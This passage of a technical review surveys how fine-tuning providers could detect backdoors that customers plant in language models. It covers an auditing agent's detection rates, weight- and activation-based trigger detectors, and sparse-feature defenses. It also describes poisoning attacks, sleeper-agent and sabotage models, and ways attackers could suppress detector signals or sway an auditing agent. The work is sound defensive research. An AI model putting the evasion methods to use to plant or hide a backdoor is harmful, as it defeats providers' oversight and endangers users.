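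Kaneko argues that a backdoor planted only through training data can't be as secret as a cryptographic one. The model must learn a rule for when to misbehave from the attacker's examples. If those examples are enough, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way.

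Kaneko tested this on four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. With an easy secret rule, which depended on the number in one position, the attacker's models distinguished triggered lists from others with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders with the same number of labeled examples reached 85% to 93%. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models memorized most of their training examples for this rule, but neither they nor the defenders did better than chance on new ones. For three published text backdoors based on sentence structure, writing style and word patterns, attackers averaged 79% to 90% and defenders 80% to 88%.

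The argument has gaps when the attacker is a customer. It assumes that the secret enters only through the answers in the training file, but a customer also writes the prompts and could design them around the secret, a case Kaneko excludes. Another gap is that the defender learns how to recognize triggered inputs, which is different from knowing whether a given model has a backdoor or how to write a triggered prompt for a safety test.

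The defender also needs examples labeled as triggered or not. Most auditors would have trouble getting them, but a provider that hosts fine-tuning has the training file. If some answers in it are openly harmful and others are refusals, the answers serve as labels. If every answer looks harmless when read alone, the provider doesn't know which examples contain the trigger.

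## Audits that read the customer's training data

A provider that hosts fine-tuning can look for a trigger in the training file that taught it to the model. The provider still has to find the pattern among thousands of examples and then check whether it changes the model's answers. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave this job to an auditing agent, a language model with tools.

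### The agent and its tools

The agent is Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, which Egler and colleagues prompted but didn't train for the task. It has access to the training file, the original model and the customized model. It decides what to look at and in which order, then writes a report and gives a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider then blocks or holds every model that scores at or above a chosen threshold.

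Egler and colleagues built six tools and compared different combinations of them:

- **Training data:** the agent opens the file one example at a time.
- **Summary:** instances of a smaller model read the whole file in chunks of 100 examples and copy out anything suspicious, and another instance condenses what they found.
- **Querying:** the agent sends the same prompt to the original and the customized model and compares the answers.
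- **Standard benchmark:** the agent runs the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues compiled and gets back the share of harmful answers.
- **Elicited benchmark:** the agent runs the same requests after changing the system prompt or the wording of each request, and can decode the answers before the judge scores them.
- **Python:** the agent writes and runs code, mostly to encode and decode text.

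A simple audit that reads the training data and queries the model takes about 24 steps and several minutes, and costs about $1. The fine-tuning jobs in the study cost $120 on average, so the audit adds less than 1% to the cost.

### Eight attacks and five harmless jobs

Egler and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service, starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight copied published attacks. Two depend on a particular system prompt, and two teach the model to exchange encoded harmful text. Another hides a few bad examples in a large harmless file. One uses insecure code to cause emergent misalignment, and one puts the same behavior behind a trigger, with data from Betley and colleagues' study. The last trains the model on number sequences written by a misaligned model. These can pass on the misalignment even though the numbers look meaningless.

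The five harmless jobs used Alpaca; HelpSteer, a collection of helpful answers; a dataset linking proteins to diseases; texts in Kashmiri; and insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Egler and colleagues chose some of these because they were likely to cause false alarms.

OpenAI accepted and served all eight attack models. Its public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of their training files. In the file with a few hidden bad examples, it flagged only harmless examples, including a reflection on death.

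For each combination of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of attack models and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows the share of the 160 attack-model audits in which the agent caught the attack, at three false positive rates. The last column is the probability that a random audit of an attack model scores higher than a random audit of a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

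| Tools | Caught, no false positives | Caught, 1% false positives | Caught, 5% false positives | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data, querying | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Training data, querying, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
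| Training data, querying, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Training data, querying, elicited benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Training data, querying, elicited benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

An agent that can only query the models does little better than chance, because it has no information about which prompts to try. Reading the training file alone works better than running the standard benchmark alone. The highest detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is 56.2%, which requires giving the agent every tool.

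### Why more tools didn't always help

The tool sets in the last two rows of the table differ only in whether they include Python, but the share caught at a 1% false positive rate rises from 4.2% to 56.2%. Python is very unlikely to explain the whole increase, since only two of the eight attacks use coded text. At a 5% false positive rate, the two tool sets perform almost equally well.

The likelier cause is that the strictest columns depend on very few audits. With all tools, Egler and colleagues set the threshold at 9, which 90 of the 160 attack audits and one of the 100 harmless audits reached, giving a 1% false positive rate. Raising the threshold to 10 removes that false alarm, but only 10 attack audits scored 10, so the share caught drops from 56.2% to 6.2%. If that one harmless audit had scored 8 instead of 9, the threshold could have stayed at 9 with no false alarms.

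More tools also give the agent more ways to make a harmless model misbehave. With them, it scores attack models higher and more consistently, but it also scores some harmless models higher. A provider that wants few false alarms would do better to give the agent only the training data, querying and the elicited benchmark. With those three, the agent caught 45.3% of attack models with no false positives and ranked the models most accurately overall.

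The 1% false positive rate is a rough estimate. One false alarm in 100 independent audits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7%, using the same kind of 95% limit as for clean safety tests. These audits weren't independent, since they covered only five models, and Egler and colleagues set the threshold using the same scores. Even a test that flagged none of five unrelated harmless models would only rule out false positive rates above 45%. Providers would need to run the agent on hundreds of real customers' jobs to know how often it raises false alarms.

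### Testing with the cue from the file

The elicited benchmark puts attack-specific elicitation into practice. Let $g$ be a change the agent makes to each request, such as adding a phrase it found in the file, and let $h$ be any decoding it applies to the answer. For the harmful requests $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the agent measures

$$R(g,h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(h(M(g(x_i)))\big),$$

where $J$ is the judge, as before. If $g$ and $h$ change nothing, this is the untriggered harmful rate. If $g$ adds the real trigger, it is the triggered harmful rate.

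In one audit of the backdoored model, the agent read the training file, worked out the cue and ran the benchmark with and without it. The harmful rate rose from 6.33% to 40.33% when the cue was present. The agent also found that the cue had to match exactly, and gave the model a score of 9.

Both percentages work out to whole numbers of answers if the agent ran 300 requests (19 and 121), but not if it ran 330, the benchmark size Egler and colleagues report. With either count, the gap is far too large to be chance.

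Egler and colleagues print excerpts from one audit of each model. The table lists the harmful rates and scores in those excerpts, with a dash where an excerpt has no figure.

| Customized model | Standard requests | With the cue or format from the file | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (harmless) | 7.33% | – | 2 |
| HelpSteer (harmless) | 2.33% | – | 3 |
| Kashmiri texts (harmless) | 7% | – | 4 |
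| Proteins and diseases (harmless) | 7.33% | – | 6 |
| Insecure code for teaching (harmless) | 1.67% | – | 6 |
| Insecure code behind a trigger | 6.33% | 40.33% | 9 |
| Insecure code, no trigger | 11% | – | 8 |
| Particular system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 84% | 9 |
| Particular system prompt, GPT-4.1 | 0.67% | 31.33% | 9 |
| Few bad examples in a harmless file | 2.33% | 51% | 9 |
| Coded text, simpler code | – | 48.67% | 9 |
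| Coded text, harder code | 14.33% | 34.67% | 9 |
| Number sequences | 4.33% | – | 6 |

On the standard requests, three of the five harmless models did worse than the backdoored one, so any threshold on those scores that blocked the backdoored model would also block those three. When the agent used the cue or format from the file, every attack model it tested that way gave harmful answers to more than 30% of requests. Egler and colleagues chose which examples to print, so these scores look better than the agent's average.

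The original model serves as a control, since a system prompt that asks for obedience might draw harmful answers from any model. For the file with a few hidden bad examples, the original GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to 5.33% of requests under the suspicious system prompt, compared with 51% for the customized model. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo case, the rate was 0% for the original model and 84% for the customized one.

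A high elicited rate is strong evidence that the customized model is harmful, but a low rate after a few guesses doesn't rule out a cue the agent didn't try. If the agent guesses the wrong cue, or only part of it, the model will keep refusing, as a harmless model would.

### How well the agent catches the backdoored model

The 56.2% detection rate is an average over eight very different attacks. Egler and colleagues chart the rate for each attack at a threshold of 9 but don't state the figure for the backdoored model. The agent caught every attack at least some of the time, and did worst on the number sequences, where the file contained almost no evidence of the attack. The backdoored model had some of the highest average risk scores in the study, so the agent probably caught it more than 56.2% of the time.

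This backdoor was easy to spot, however, because its trigger was a conspicuous string that recurred throughout the file. Egler and colleagues also suspect that Claude recognized the pattern because its own training data included material about "sleeper agents". A trigger that consists of a topic or a writing style would stand out less, so the high scores may not carry over to it.

Detection also depends on which model does the auditing. Given only the training data and the ability to query the fine-tuned model, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of attack audits at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, correctly gave harmless models low scores but rarely elicited the harmful behavior. Claude Opus 4 is more capable than Sonnet 4, but Anthropic's safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the dangerous or coded material, so a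 provider would need an auditor that it can exempt from such restrictions.

### When a harmless model really is less safe

Some of the false alarms were based on real behavior. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests in Kashmiri, although its answers were mostly gibberish. The protein model answered questions about weaponizing proteins that the original model had refused. In one audit, the agent got the Alpaca model to answer a disguised harmful request that the original model had recognized and refused.

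Egler and colleagues labeled models by the customer's intent, while the agent scored how much harm each model might cause. These measures differ most for honest customers whose fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals. Flagging the protein model is a false positive if the provider wants to catch malicious customers. But if the provider wants to avoid serving unsafe models, the flag may be right, and the provider should fix the model without treating the customer as an attacker.

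A persistent agent can also find a jailbreak prompt for nearly any model, including one that fine-tuning hasn't made less safe. Egler and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of how they framed the problem. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original on the same prompts helps, because the customer's fine-tuning didn't cause a weakness that both models share. Some differences are also too small to matter. The Alpaca model's harmful rate was only two points above the original's, and most of its "harmful" answers were investment tips or political messages.

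### Ten attackers among 10,000 jobs

The earlier example of 10 backdoored models in a month of about 10,000 jobs assumed a test that caught them all, with a false positive rate of 1%. With all tools and a threshold of 9, the agent would catch only about 6 of the 10 and raise the same 100 or so false alarms. The probability that a flagged job is malicious is

$$\frac{0.562 \times 0.001}{0.562 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.053,$$

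or about one in 19. Four attackers would get their models served. If the true false positive rate were 4.7%, there would be about 470 false alarms, and only about one flagged job in 85 would be malicious.

Lowering the threshold gains too little to justify the extra false alarms. At a 5% false positive rate, the agent catches 60.1% of attackers instead of 56.2%. In this example, that means fewer than one extra attacker every two months, with 400 more false alarms every month. At the original threshold, half of the flagged jobs would be malicious only if attackers sent about 1.7% of all jobs, 17 times the share in the example.

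Better audits could reduce the false alarms. Egler and colleagues tried a "super-agent" that reads the conclusions of ten separate audits, can check their full transcripts, and investigates further before giving a final score. Given only the training data and the ability to query the model, it caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single agent may fixate on one odd example, and comparing ten audits helps correct that. The super-agent costs at least ten times as much, so auditing 10,000 jobs this way would cost more than $100,000. That is under a tenth of the $1.2 million price of the jobs themselves, at $120 each.

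An auditor that produces no false positives in a small test may still produce them in practice. A super-agent with a false positive rate of 0.5% would have about a 61% chance of producing none in 100 audits of honest customers, but it would flag an average of 50 honest customers in every 10,000.

### What to do with a high score

Given these numbers, a provider shouldn't reject every flagged job automatically, but it could hold the model and have a person review the case. About 106 cases a month is roughly five per working day, which a small team could handle. The reviewer can start from the agent's report, which for the backdoored model includes the suspected cue and the harmful rates with and without it. The reviewer can then rerun the benchmark with that cue on both models instead of relying on the score.

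The reviewer should rerun the agent's audit, because the agent makes mistakes. Its report on the HelpSteer model counts 4 concerning answers out of 172 test cases, but the benchmark has a different number of cases. If the agent found something odd in the data but couldn't get the fine-tuned model to give more harmful answers than the original model did, the fine-tuned model is a good candidate for release.

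Middling scores warrant milder measures. In the Kashmiri audit, which ended with a score of 4, the agent recommended retraining the model or adding safety filters for requests in Kashmiri. A provider could also serve such a model with live filters that the customer can't relax, and audit it again if the filters catch harmful answers. An honest customer would then usually face a delay or a stricter filter instead of a rejection. However, human review requires the provider's staff to read private training data, and some customers will object to that.

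Counting each customer's failures helps with audits as well as safety tests. If an attacker submitted the same kind of job three times and each audit independently had a 56.2% chance of catching it, at least one model would get through 82% of the time. Audits of similar jobs will tend to agree, so the actual figure could be higher or lower. A provider can remove most of the benefit of trying again by suspending the customer's new jobs after the first serious flag until someone has reviewed it.

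### Attackers who expect an audit

All eight attacks predate the agent, so none was designed to fool it. Egler and colleagues tried and failed to distract the agent by adding to the training data, but they expect that a skilled attacker could produce data that it can't interpret or that sways its judgment. They don't consider the agent ready for production, because its detection rate of around 50% still lets attackers evade it often.

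In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), language-model auditors that read the training data reliably flagged several earlier attacks but had difficulty detecting a newer one.

Attackers will use the attack the audit is worst at detecting, so the average of 56.2% probably overstates how well the agent would do once attackers know about it. Providers could compensate by updating the agent's instructions and tools as researchers publish new attacks. Egler and colleagues kept the prompts general so that the agent wouldn't be tied to the attacks they already knew.

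### Audits without the training data

Several 2026 studies of auditors who can't see the training file help show how useful the file is. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection methods on a benchmark of backdoored models. Some methods detected that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably elicited the backdoor behavior. In *Localize-and-Detect*, the auditor can query the original and fine-tuned models and see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Without the data, the auditor has to start from a list of tasks that the attacker might have poisoned, and the method assumes that the poisoned task is on the list. A provider with the file could take that list from the data.

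Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train models to describe their own hidden behavior. They fine-tuned about 600 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known quirk or backdoor. They also trained an adapter, a single small set of added weights that makes any of these versions describe what it has learned when asked. When attached to a new fine-tune of the same base model, the adapter can produce a description of behavior that was not in the adapter's training data.

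They tested it on nine models that answered coded harmful requests, similar to the two coded attacks in the auditing-agent study. Another model condensed the answers into five guesses about the hidden behavior, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of attempts. The method succeeded at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter described how the model no longer refused, but never mentioned the code.

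The 57.8% measures something different from the auditing agent's 56.2%. The method makes five guesses about every model, so it would also make five about a harmless one, and the success rate doesn't penalize false alarms. In a separate test for models that hide their abilities, the adapter reported this behavior in 33.0% of answers from models that did it and 15.8% of answers from comparable models that didn't. An auditing agent could still use the guesses as leads and test them against the training file.

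That combination has worked in a related setting. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 models that each have a hidden behavior and were trained not to confess it. An agent that could use the adapter identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would accuse a harmless model, because every model in it has a hidden behavior. *AuditBench* also warns that a tool that works on models trained one way often fails on models trained another way, and that behavior planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than behavior that develops gradually. The second warning matters less for a provider, since customers' jobs are usually narrow fine-tunes too.

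Anthropic uses auditing agents on its own models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with such an agent audited five test models, identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did, whereas a customer's backdoor is meant to stay hidden. A developer also audits a few of its own models at length, with staff who know them well, while a fine-tuning provider would have to audit thousands of strangers' models within minutes of training. The documents that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google write for fine-tuning customers don't mention an agent that reads the training file and then tests the model with what it finds.

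## Detection from a model's weights and internal activity

A provider can also inspect the customized model. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has to do this, because they never see the training file. The inspector can study the model's weights, its answers, or its activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. Activations depend on the input, so an inspector who doesn't know the trigger may never see the ones it causes. The weights are the same for every input, and planting the backdoor has already changed them. The undetectability proofs described earlier don't rule out finding that change in a model that a customer fine-tuned through a hosted service, since most of them apply only when the attacker builds the weights.

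### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to find part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The inspector takes a trusted model fine-tuned from the same base and subtracts its weights from the suspect's. The next step is to calculate how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. At layer $l$, the score of token $k$ is

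$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \big\|\Delta W^M_l\, x_l[k]\big\|,$$

where $\Delta W^M_l$ is the difference in one weight matrix, $\mathcal{M}_l$ is a group of matrices that read the token at that layer, and $x_l[k]$ is the token's internal representation when it reaches the layer. The inspector measures $x_l[k]$ on the base model, once, and reuses it for every suspect. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular token, that token should score high.

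The raw scores are nearly useless, because most of what they pick up comes from the base model. Two unrelated harmless fine-tunes of the same base had scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in harmless fine-tunes:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

Here $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the token's average score and standard deviation over pairs of harmless fine-tunes. Suppose one token scores 5 in the suspect model and averages 2 in the harmless pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its $z$ is 6. Another token with the same standard deviation scores 9 but averages 8.5, so its $z$ is only 1 and it ranks lower despite its higher raw score. Five harmless fine-tunes are enough, and they don't have to share the suspect's task.

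The method keeps each token's highest $z$ over several early layers and returns the top token that is a word or a piece of one. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two models with about 360 million parameters, that token was part of the trigger. The method also succeeded in all six tests on a third model with 500 million parameters, which the paper reports separately because that model had learned the underlying task poorly. The researcher fixed the scoring procedure before making up the triggers for these tests, which makes the result more convincing than most in this area. The choice of layers was less independent of the tests, since it was based on experiments that included some of the GPT-2 triggers.

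To decide whether a model has a backdoor, the inspector compares its highest $z$ with the highest among harmless models. At first this flagged two of six harmless models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in that run. A hosted service would need this correction because customers can choose the learning rate. With only six harmless models tested, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

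A single token is only part of the trigger phrase, but a provider can search the training file for it, read the examples that contain it, and run the harmful-request benchmark with the phrase those examples share. An inspector without the file has to guess the rest of the phrase.

### Larger models and informed attackers

Nobody knows whether the method works on models of commercial size, and results from similar methods are discouraging. The paper cites a detector that classifies adapters as clean or poisoned. Its ranking accuracy fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (0.5 is chance). The paper's own backdoors also made models agree with users' wrong answers, which is very different from complying with harmful requests.

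The training method could matter too. The paper's models were fully fine-tuned, while hosted services may train only an adapter. A study the paper cites found that poisoned and clean adapters differed little in early layers and much more in later ones, so with adapters the signal might lie outside the layers this method reads.

An attacker who knows the formula and controls the training can suppress the signal. In the paper's test of such an attacker, the method's recovery fell from two of two triggers to none, while the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first at some individual layer in all eight models from that test, but the final ranking lost this evidence. Reporting one candidate per layer and matrix group would have found the trigger, but it is unknown how many false alarms this would add.

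This attack is a serious problem for anyone who downloads models from strangers. It is harder for a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service to carry out, because it requires changing the training loss, and the provider runs that code. The customer could still try to get a similar effect through the choice of training examples, which the paper doesn't test.

### Leaked examples and unusual attention

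In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft describe a scanner that needs only the model's files, with no reference model or knowledge of the trigger. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorize the poisoned training examples and can be made to repeat them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings for how it picks words. The model often writes out whole training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in this text.

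Each recurring string $x$ gets a score, averaged over a set $P$ of ordinary prompts:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the three terms, all of which should be low for a real trigger. The first term measures attention, which determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another while the rest of the prompt mostly ignores them. The second term is low when the model's next words become very predictable, and the third is low when the answer the model gave without $x$ becomes unlikely.

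The scanner then puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behavior changes. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of the 13 harmless models. But those 41 models all had the same backdoor, which made them repeat one fixed sentence. They ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the five that the scanner missed all had 8 billion or fewer. The scanner also detected five of six models with a backdoor for insecure code. In one of those, it found a string that worked as a trigger but didn't resemble the real one.

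The false positive rate could be as high as 21% even with no false alarms among 13 models. The final check also requires knowing roughly what the backdoor does. It looks for a fixed sentence by measuring how similar the answers are to one another, and for insecure code by counting vulnerabilities. Neither method would detect a model that starts complying with harmful requests, because its answers differ from request to request. A provider could replace this step with the harmful-request benchmark. Testing ten candidates on the 330 requests of Qi and colleagues would take 3,300 requests.

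The attention signal might also be weaker for a backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests. A model that outputs one fixed sentence can ignore the rest of the prompt, but a model has to read the request to answer it or to write insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a fainter attention pattern for the insecure-code backdoor.

The scanner depends on memorization, which may not happen with every trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for leaked examples in a model they had backdoored and found only weak evidence of memorization. A provider can take candidate strings from the training file instead of relying on leaked examples.

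### Triggers that work when slightly wrong

An inspector can often set off a backdoor without the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. The Llama models responded to most combinations of three or more trigger tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words not used in training also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

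The Llama model that Souly and colleagues examined mostly ignored inputs that only resembled its trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could use further training to make a model respond only to the exact trigger. Finding nothing with partial guesses therefore doesn't show that a model has no hidden trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their models, and both did worse than in their original papers. On the 12 Llama-3.1-8B models, the detection rate was 83% for the new scanner, 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, even though ICLScan requires the exact target sentence as input. The new scanner could also do worse when other researchers test it on backdoors they built.

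### Matching activations to a clean model

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that a simple classifier, or probe, could predict from a sleeper agent's activations whether it was about to misbehave. To build the probe, an inspector takes general questions that a well-behaved model and a misbehaving one would answer differently, averages the activations for each kind of answer, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's activations, and the probe measures how far the activations for a new input lie along it. The inspector can build the probe without knowing the trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that detecting the backdoor still requires prompts that activate it.

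The method of Haselhorst and colleagues is meant to work with prompts that merely come near the trigger. The inspector takes a clean model, the anchor, and fine-tunes it to have the same activations as the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{\theta}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $h_l(x)$ is a model's activations at layer $l$ on prompt $x$. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behavior. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because almost no ordinary prompt comes near the trigger. The inspector then sends both models a wider range of prompts and ranks them by how much the activations differ.

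In one test, the fine-tuned model quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts, and the group that mentioned Harry Potter without gushing came first, which would have given an inspector a good clue to the trigger. A group about obsession with other fictional franchises also scored unusually high.

The table shows this model and four backdoored models by other researchers, three of which comply with harmful requests when triggered. The middle columns show how many standard deviations the average difference is above that for ordinary prompts. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the ten highest-ranked groups pointed to the backdoor. A random order would score about 0.01 to 0.02.

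| Backdoored model | With the trigger | Near misses | Top-ten ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Fixed sentence after a marker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
| Harmful compliance, fixed passage around the request | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.30 |
| Harmful compliance, fixed suffix (first model) | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.68 |
| Harmful compliance, fixed suffix (second model) | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.68 |

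The very large numbers in the first results column come from prompts containing the trigger, which an inspector wouldn't have. The last column is closer to the inspector's situation. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups without knowing the triggers, but the researchers had it include a few groups close to the triggers. Opus 4.7 also judged which groups were relevant, so the ranking scores are approximate.

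Arbitrary strings are the hardest triggers for this method because no ordinary prompt resembles them. The two models with a secret suffix still ranked well, apparently because they handled harmful requests differently from the anchor even without the suffix. But their anchor was only a related model, and two chat models from the same family may handle such requests differently even if neither has a backdoor. A provider has the exact model the fine-tuning job started from, which removes this ambiguity.

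The method is harder to use on customers' models because honest customers also train them to do something unusual on a narrow range of inputs, such as answering insurance claims in a fixed format. If the ordinary prompts don't cover that task, it may look like a backdoor in the ranking. Haselhorst and colleagues had a similar problem with a model trained to cheat on coding tests. The model differed most on prompts about grading, and they couldn't fully separate the hidden behavior from the effects of training in that area. They report rankings but no false positive rate for whole models.

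They also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. The backdoor then worked between 13% and 48% of the time, depending on the settings, instead of always. That result is encouraging but covers only one backdoor. A customer using a hosted fine-tuning service couldn't make this change to the training, and the same is true of the attack on the weight-based method.

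### Sparse features

Activations are hard to interpret because each number in them usually helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" out of thousands, and many of these features correspond to something recognizable. Researchers hope that some will correspond to a backdoor.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of learning features from the activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave a certain year. Learning features from the difference between the two models' activations worked far better than learning them from both sets of activations side by side. The best feature learned from the difference was active only on triggered prompts, while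 the best side-by-side feature was hardly better than chance at identifying them.

The best feature was active on 25% of triggered prompts, the most the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 of them, and 500 of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore reach only 125 of those 500. The more important limitation is that Kumar picked the best feature using prompts labeled as triggered or not. Someone without those labels would have thousands of features and no obvious way to choose among them.

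Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for features shared by different backdoors, which an inspector could learn from known backdoors and use on unknown ones. For three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, they compared the activations of clean and backdoored versions of the model on the same triggered prompts. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the backdoors. Suppressing one of the five cut the success of a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests by 98%. It also cut the success of a backdoor that gave harmful advice to users from one country by 79%, though that backdoor hadn't been used to choose the features. However, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched languages after a trigger, some features were almost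 perfect indicators of the trigger but didn't control the behavior.

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a classifier on one backdoor and applied it unchanged to others. Its ranking accuracy was between 0.60 and 0.81 on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and it did better than their reconstruction of Anthropic's probe on most of them. The classifier was scored on telling triggered prompts from ordinary ones, so it would be of little use for testing a model before it is served. A provider could run it on live requests alongside its filters, but at this accuracy it would be too unreliable to block requests by itself.

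### Suppressing the features during training

Shared features may be more useful for preventing backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues removed the shared features from the activations while fine-tuning models on poisoned data, which makes the models less likely to learn to rely on them. The table shows how often the backdoor in Qwen3-8B worked on triggered prompts.

| Backdoor | Used to find the features | Ordinary fine-tuning | Features suppressed |
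|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | 95.0% | 3.0% |
| Repeating a fixed threat | Yes | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmful advice to users from one country | No | 89.0% | 2.0% |
| Misjudging the tone of a text | No | 100.0% | 8.6% |

The bottom two rows are the fairer test, because the method worked there on backdoors it wasn't built from. But backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests were harder to prevent, and on Gemma-3-4B the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32.3% to 29.2%.

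This method suits a provider better than most inspectors, because the provider runs the training and could apply the suppression to every job without knowing whether there is a trigger. The provider would need a sparse autoencoder for each base model and would have to plant some practice backdoors to find the features. Mahmoud and colleagues warn that suppressing too many features could harm ordinary behavior, and that nobody has tested the method against attackers who know about it. Before relying on it, a provider should check that honest customers' models still learn their tasks, as Qi, Panda and colleagues did for their method of protecting first tokens.

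### Training a model to name its trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to get backdoored models to reveal their own triggers. When asked, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters couldn't name them, and their guesses scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the real trigger. Language models often fail to reverse what they learned, so a model that has learned "this trigger leads to that answer" may be unable to say which trigger leads to the answer.

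Reversing the training examples, so that the model learned to produce the prompt from the answer, raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even with the best of 200 guesses. Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, which the training procedure added to ten harmful requests, rewarding the model if it now complied. This reward estimated how often the model would comply with harmful requests if the guess replaced the real trigger. A second reward favored short guesses. After brief training, the models abruptly began naming their triggers.

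Shen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95.6% in detecting triggered inputs across five kinds of backdoor. Further training with the recovered triggers cut the backdoors' success by 73.18% on average. These results are strong, but the inspector has to know what harmful behavior to look for. The reversed examples also come from the poisoned training data, so someone who has only the model can't use the method. A provider with that data can search it directly for the trigger.

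The procedure could also mislead an inspector, because the same rewards would train a harmless model to find any short string that gets past its refusals, and it might find an ordinary jailbreak prompt. As with the auditing agent's findings, the inspector would also have to try each proposed trigger on the original model.

### What a provider could use

The studies above tested these detectors only on models with at most 32 billion parameters, while Microsoft offers fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model. Some of the tests were also much less blind than others.

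| Method | Parameters of tested models | Triggers | What the inspector knew or needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | About 0.36 to 0.5 billion | Short phrases | A trusted fine-tune and five other clean ones, no knowledge of the trigger |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 0.27 to 14 billion | Fixed strings | Model files and a test suited to the behavior |
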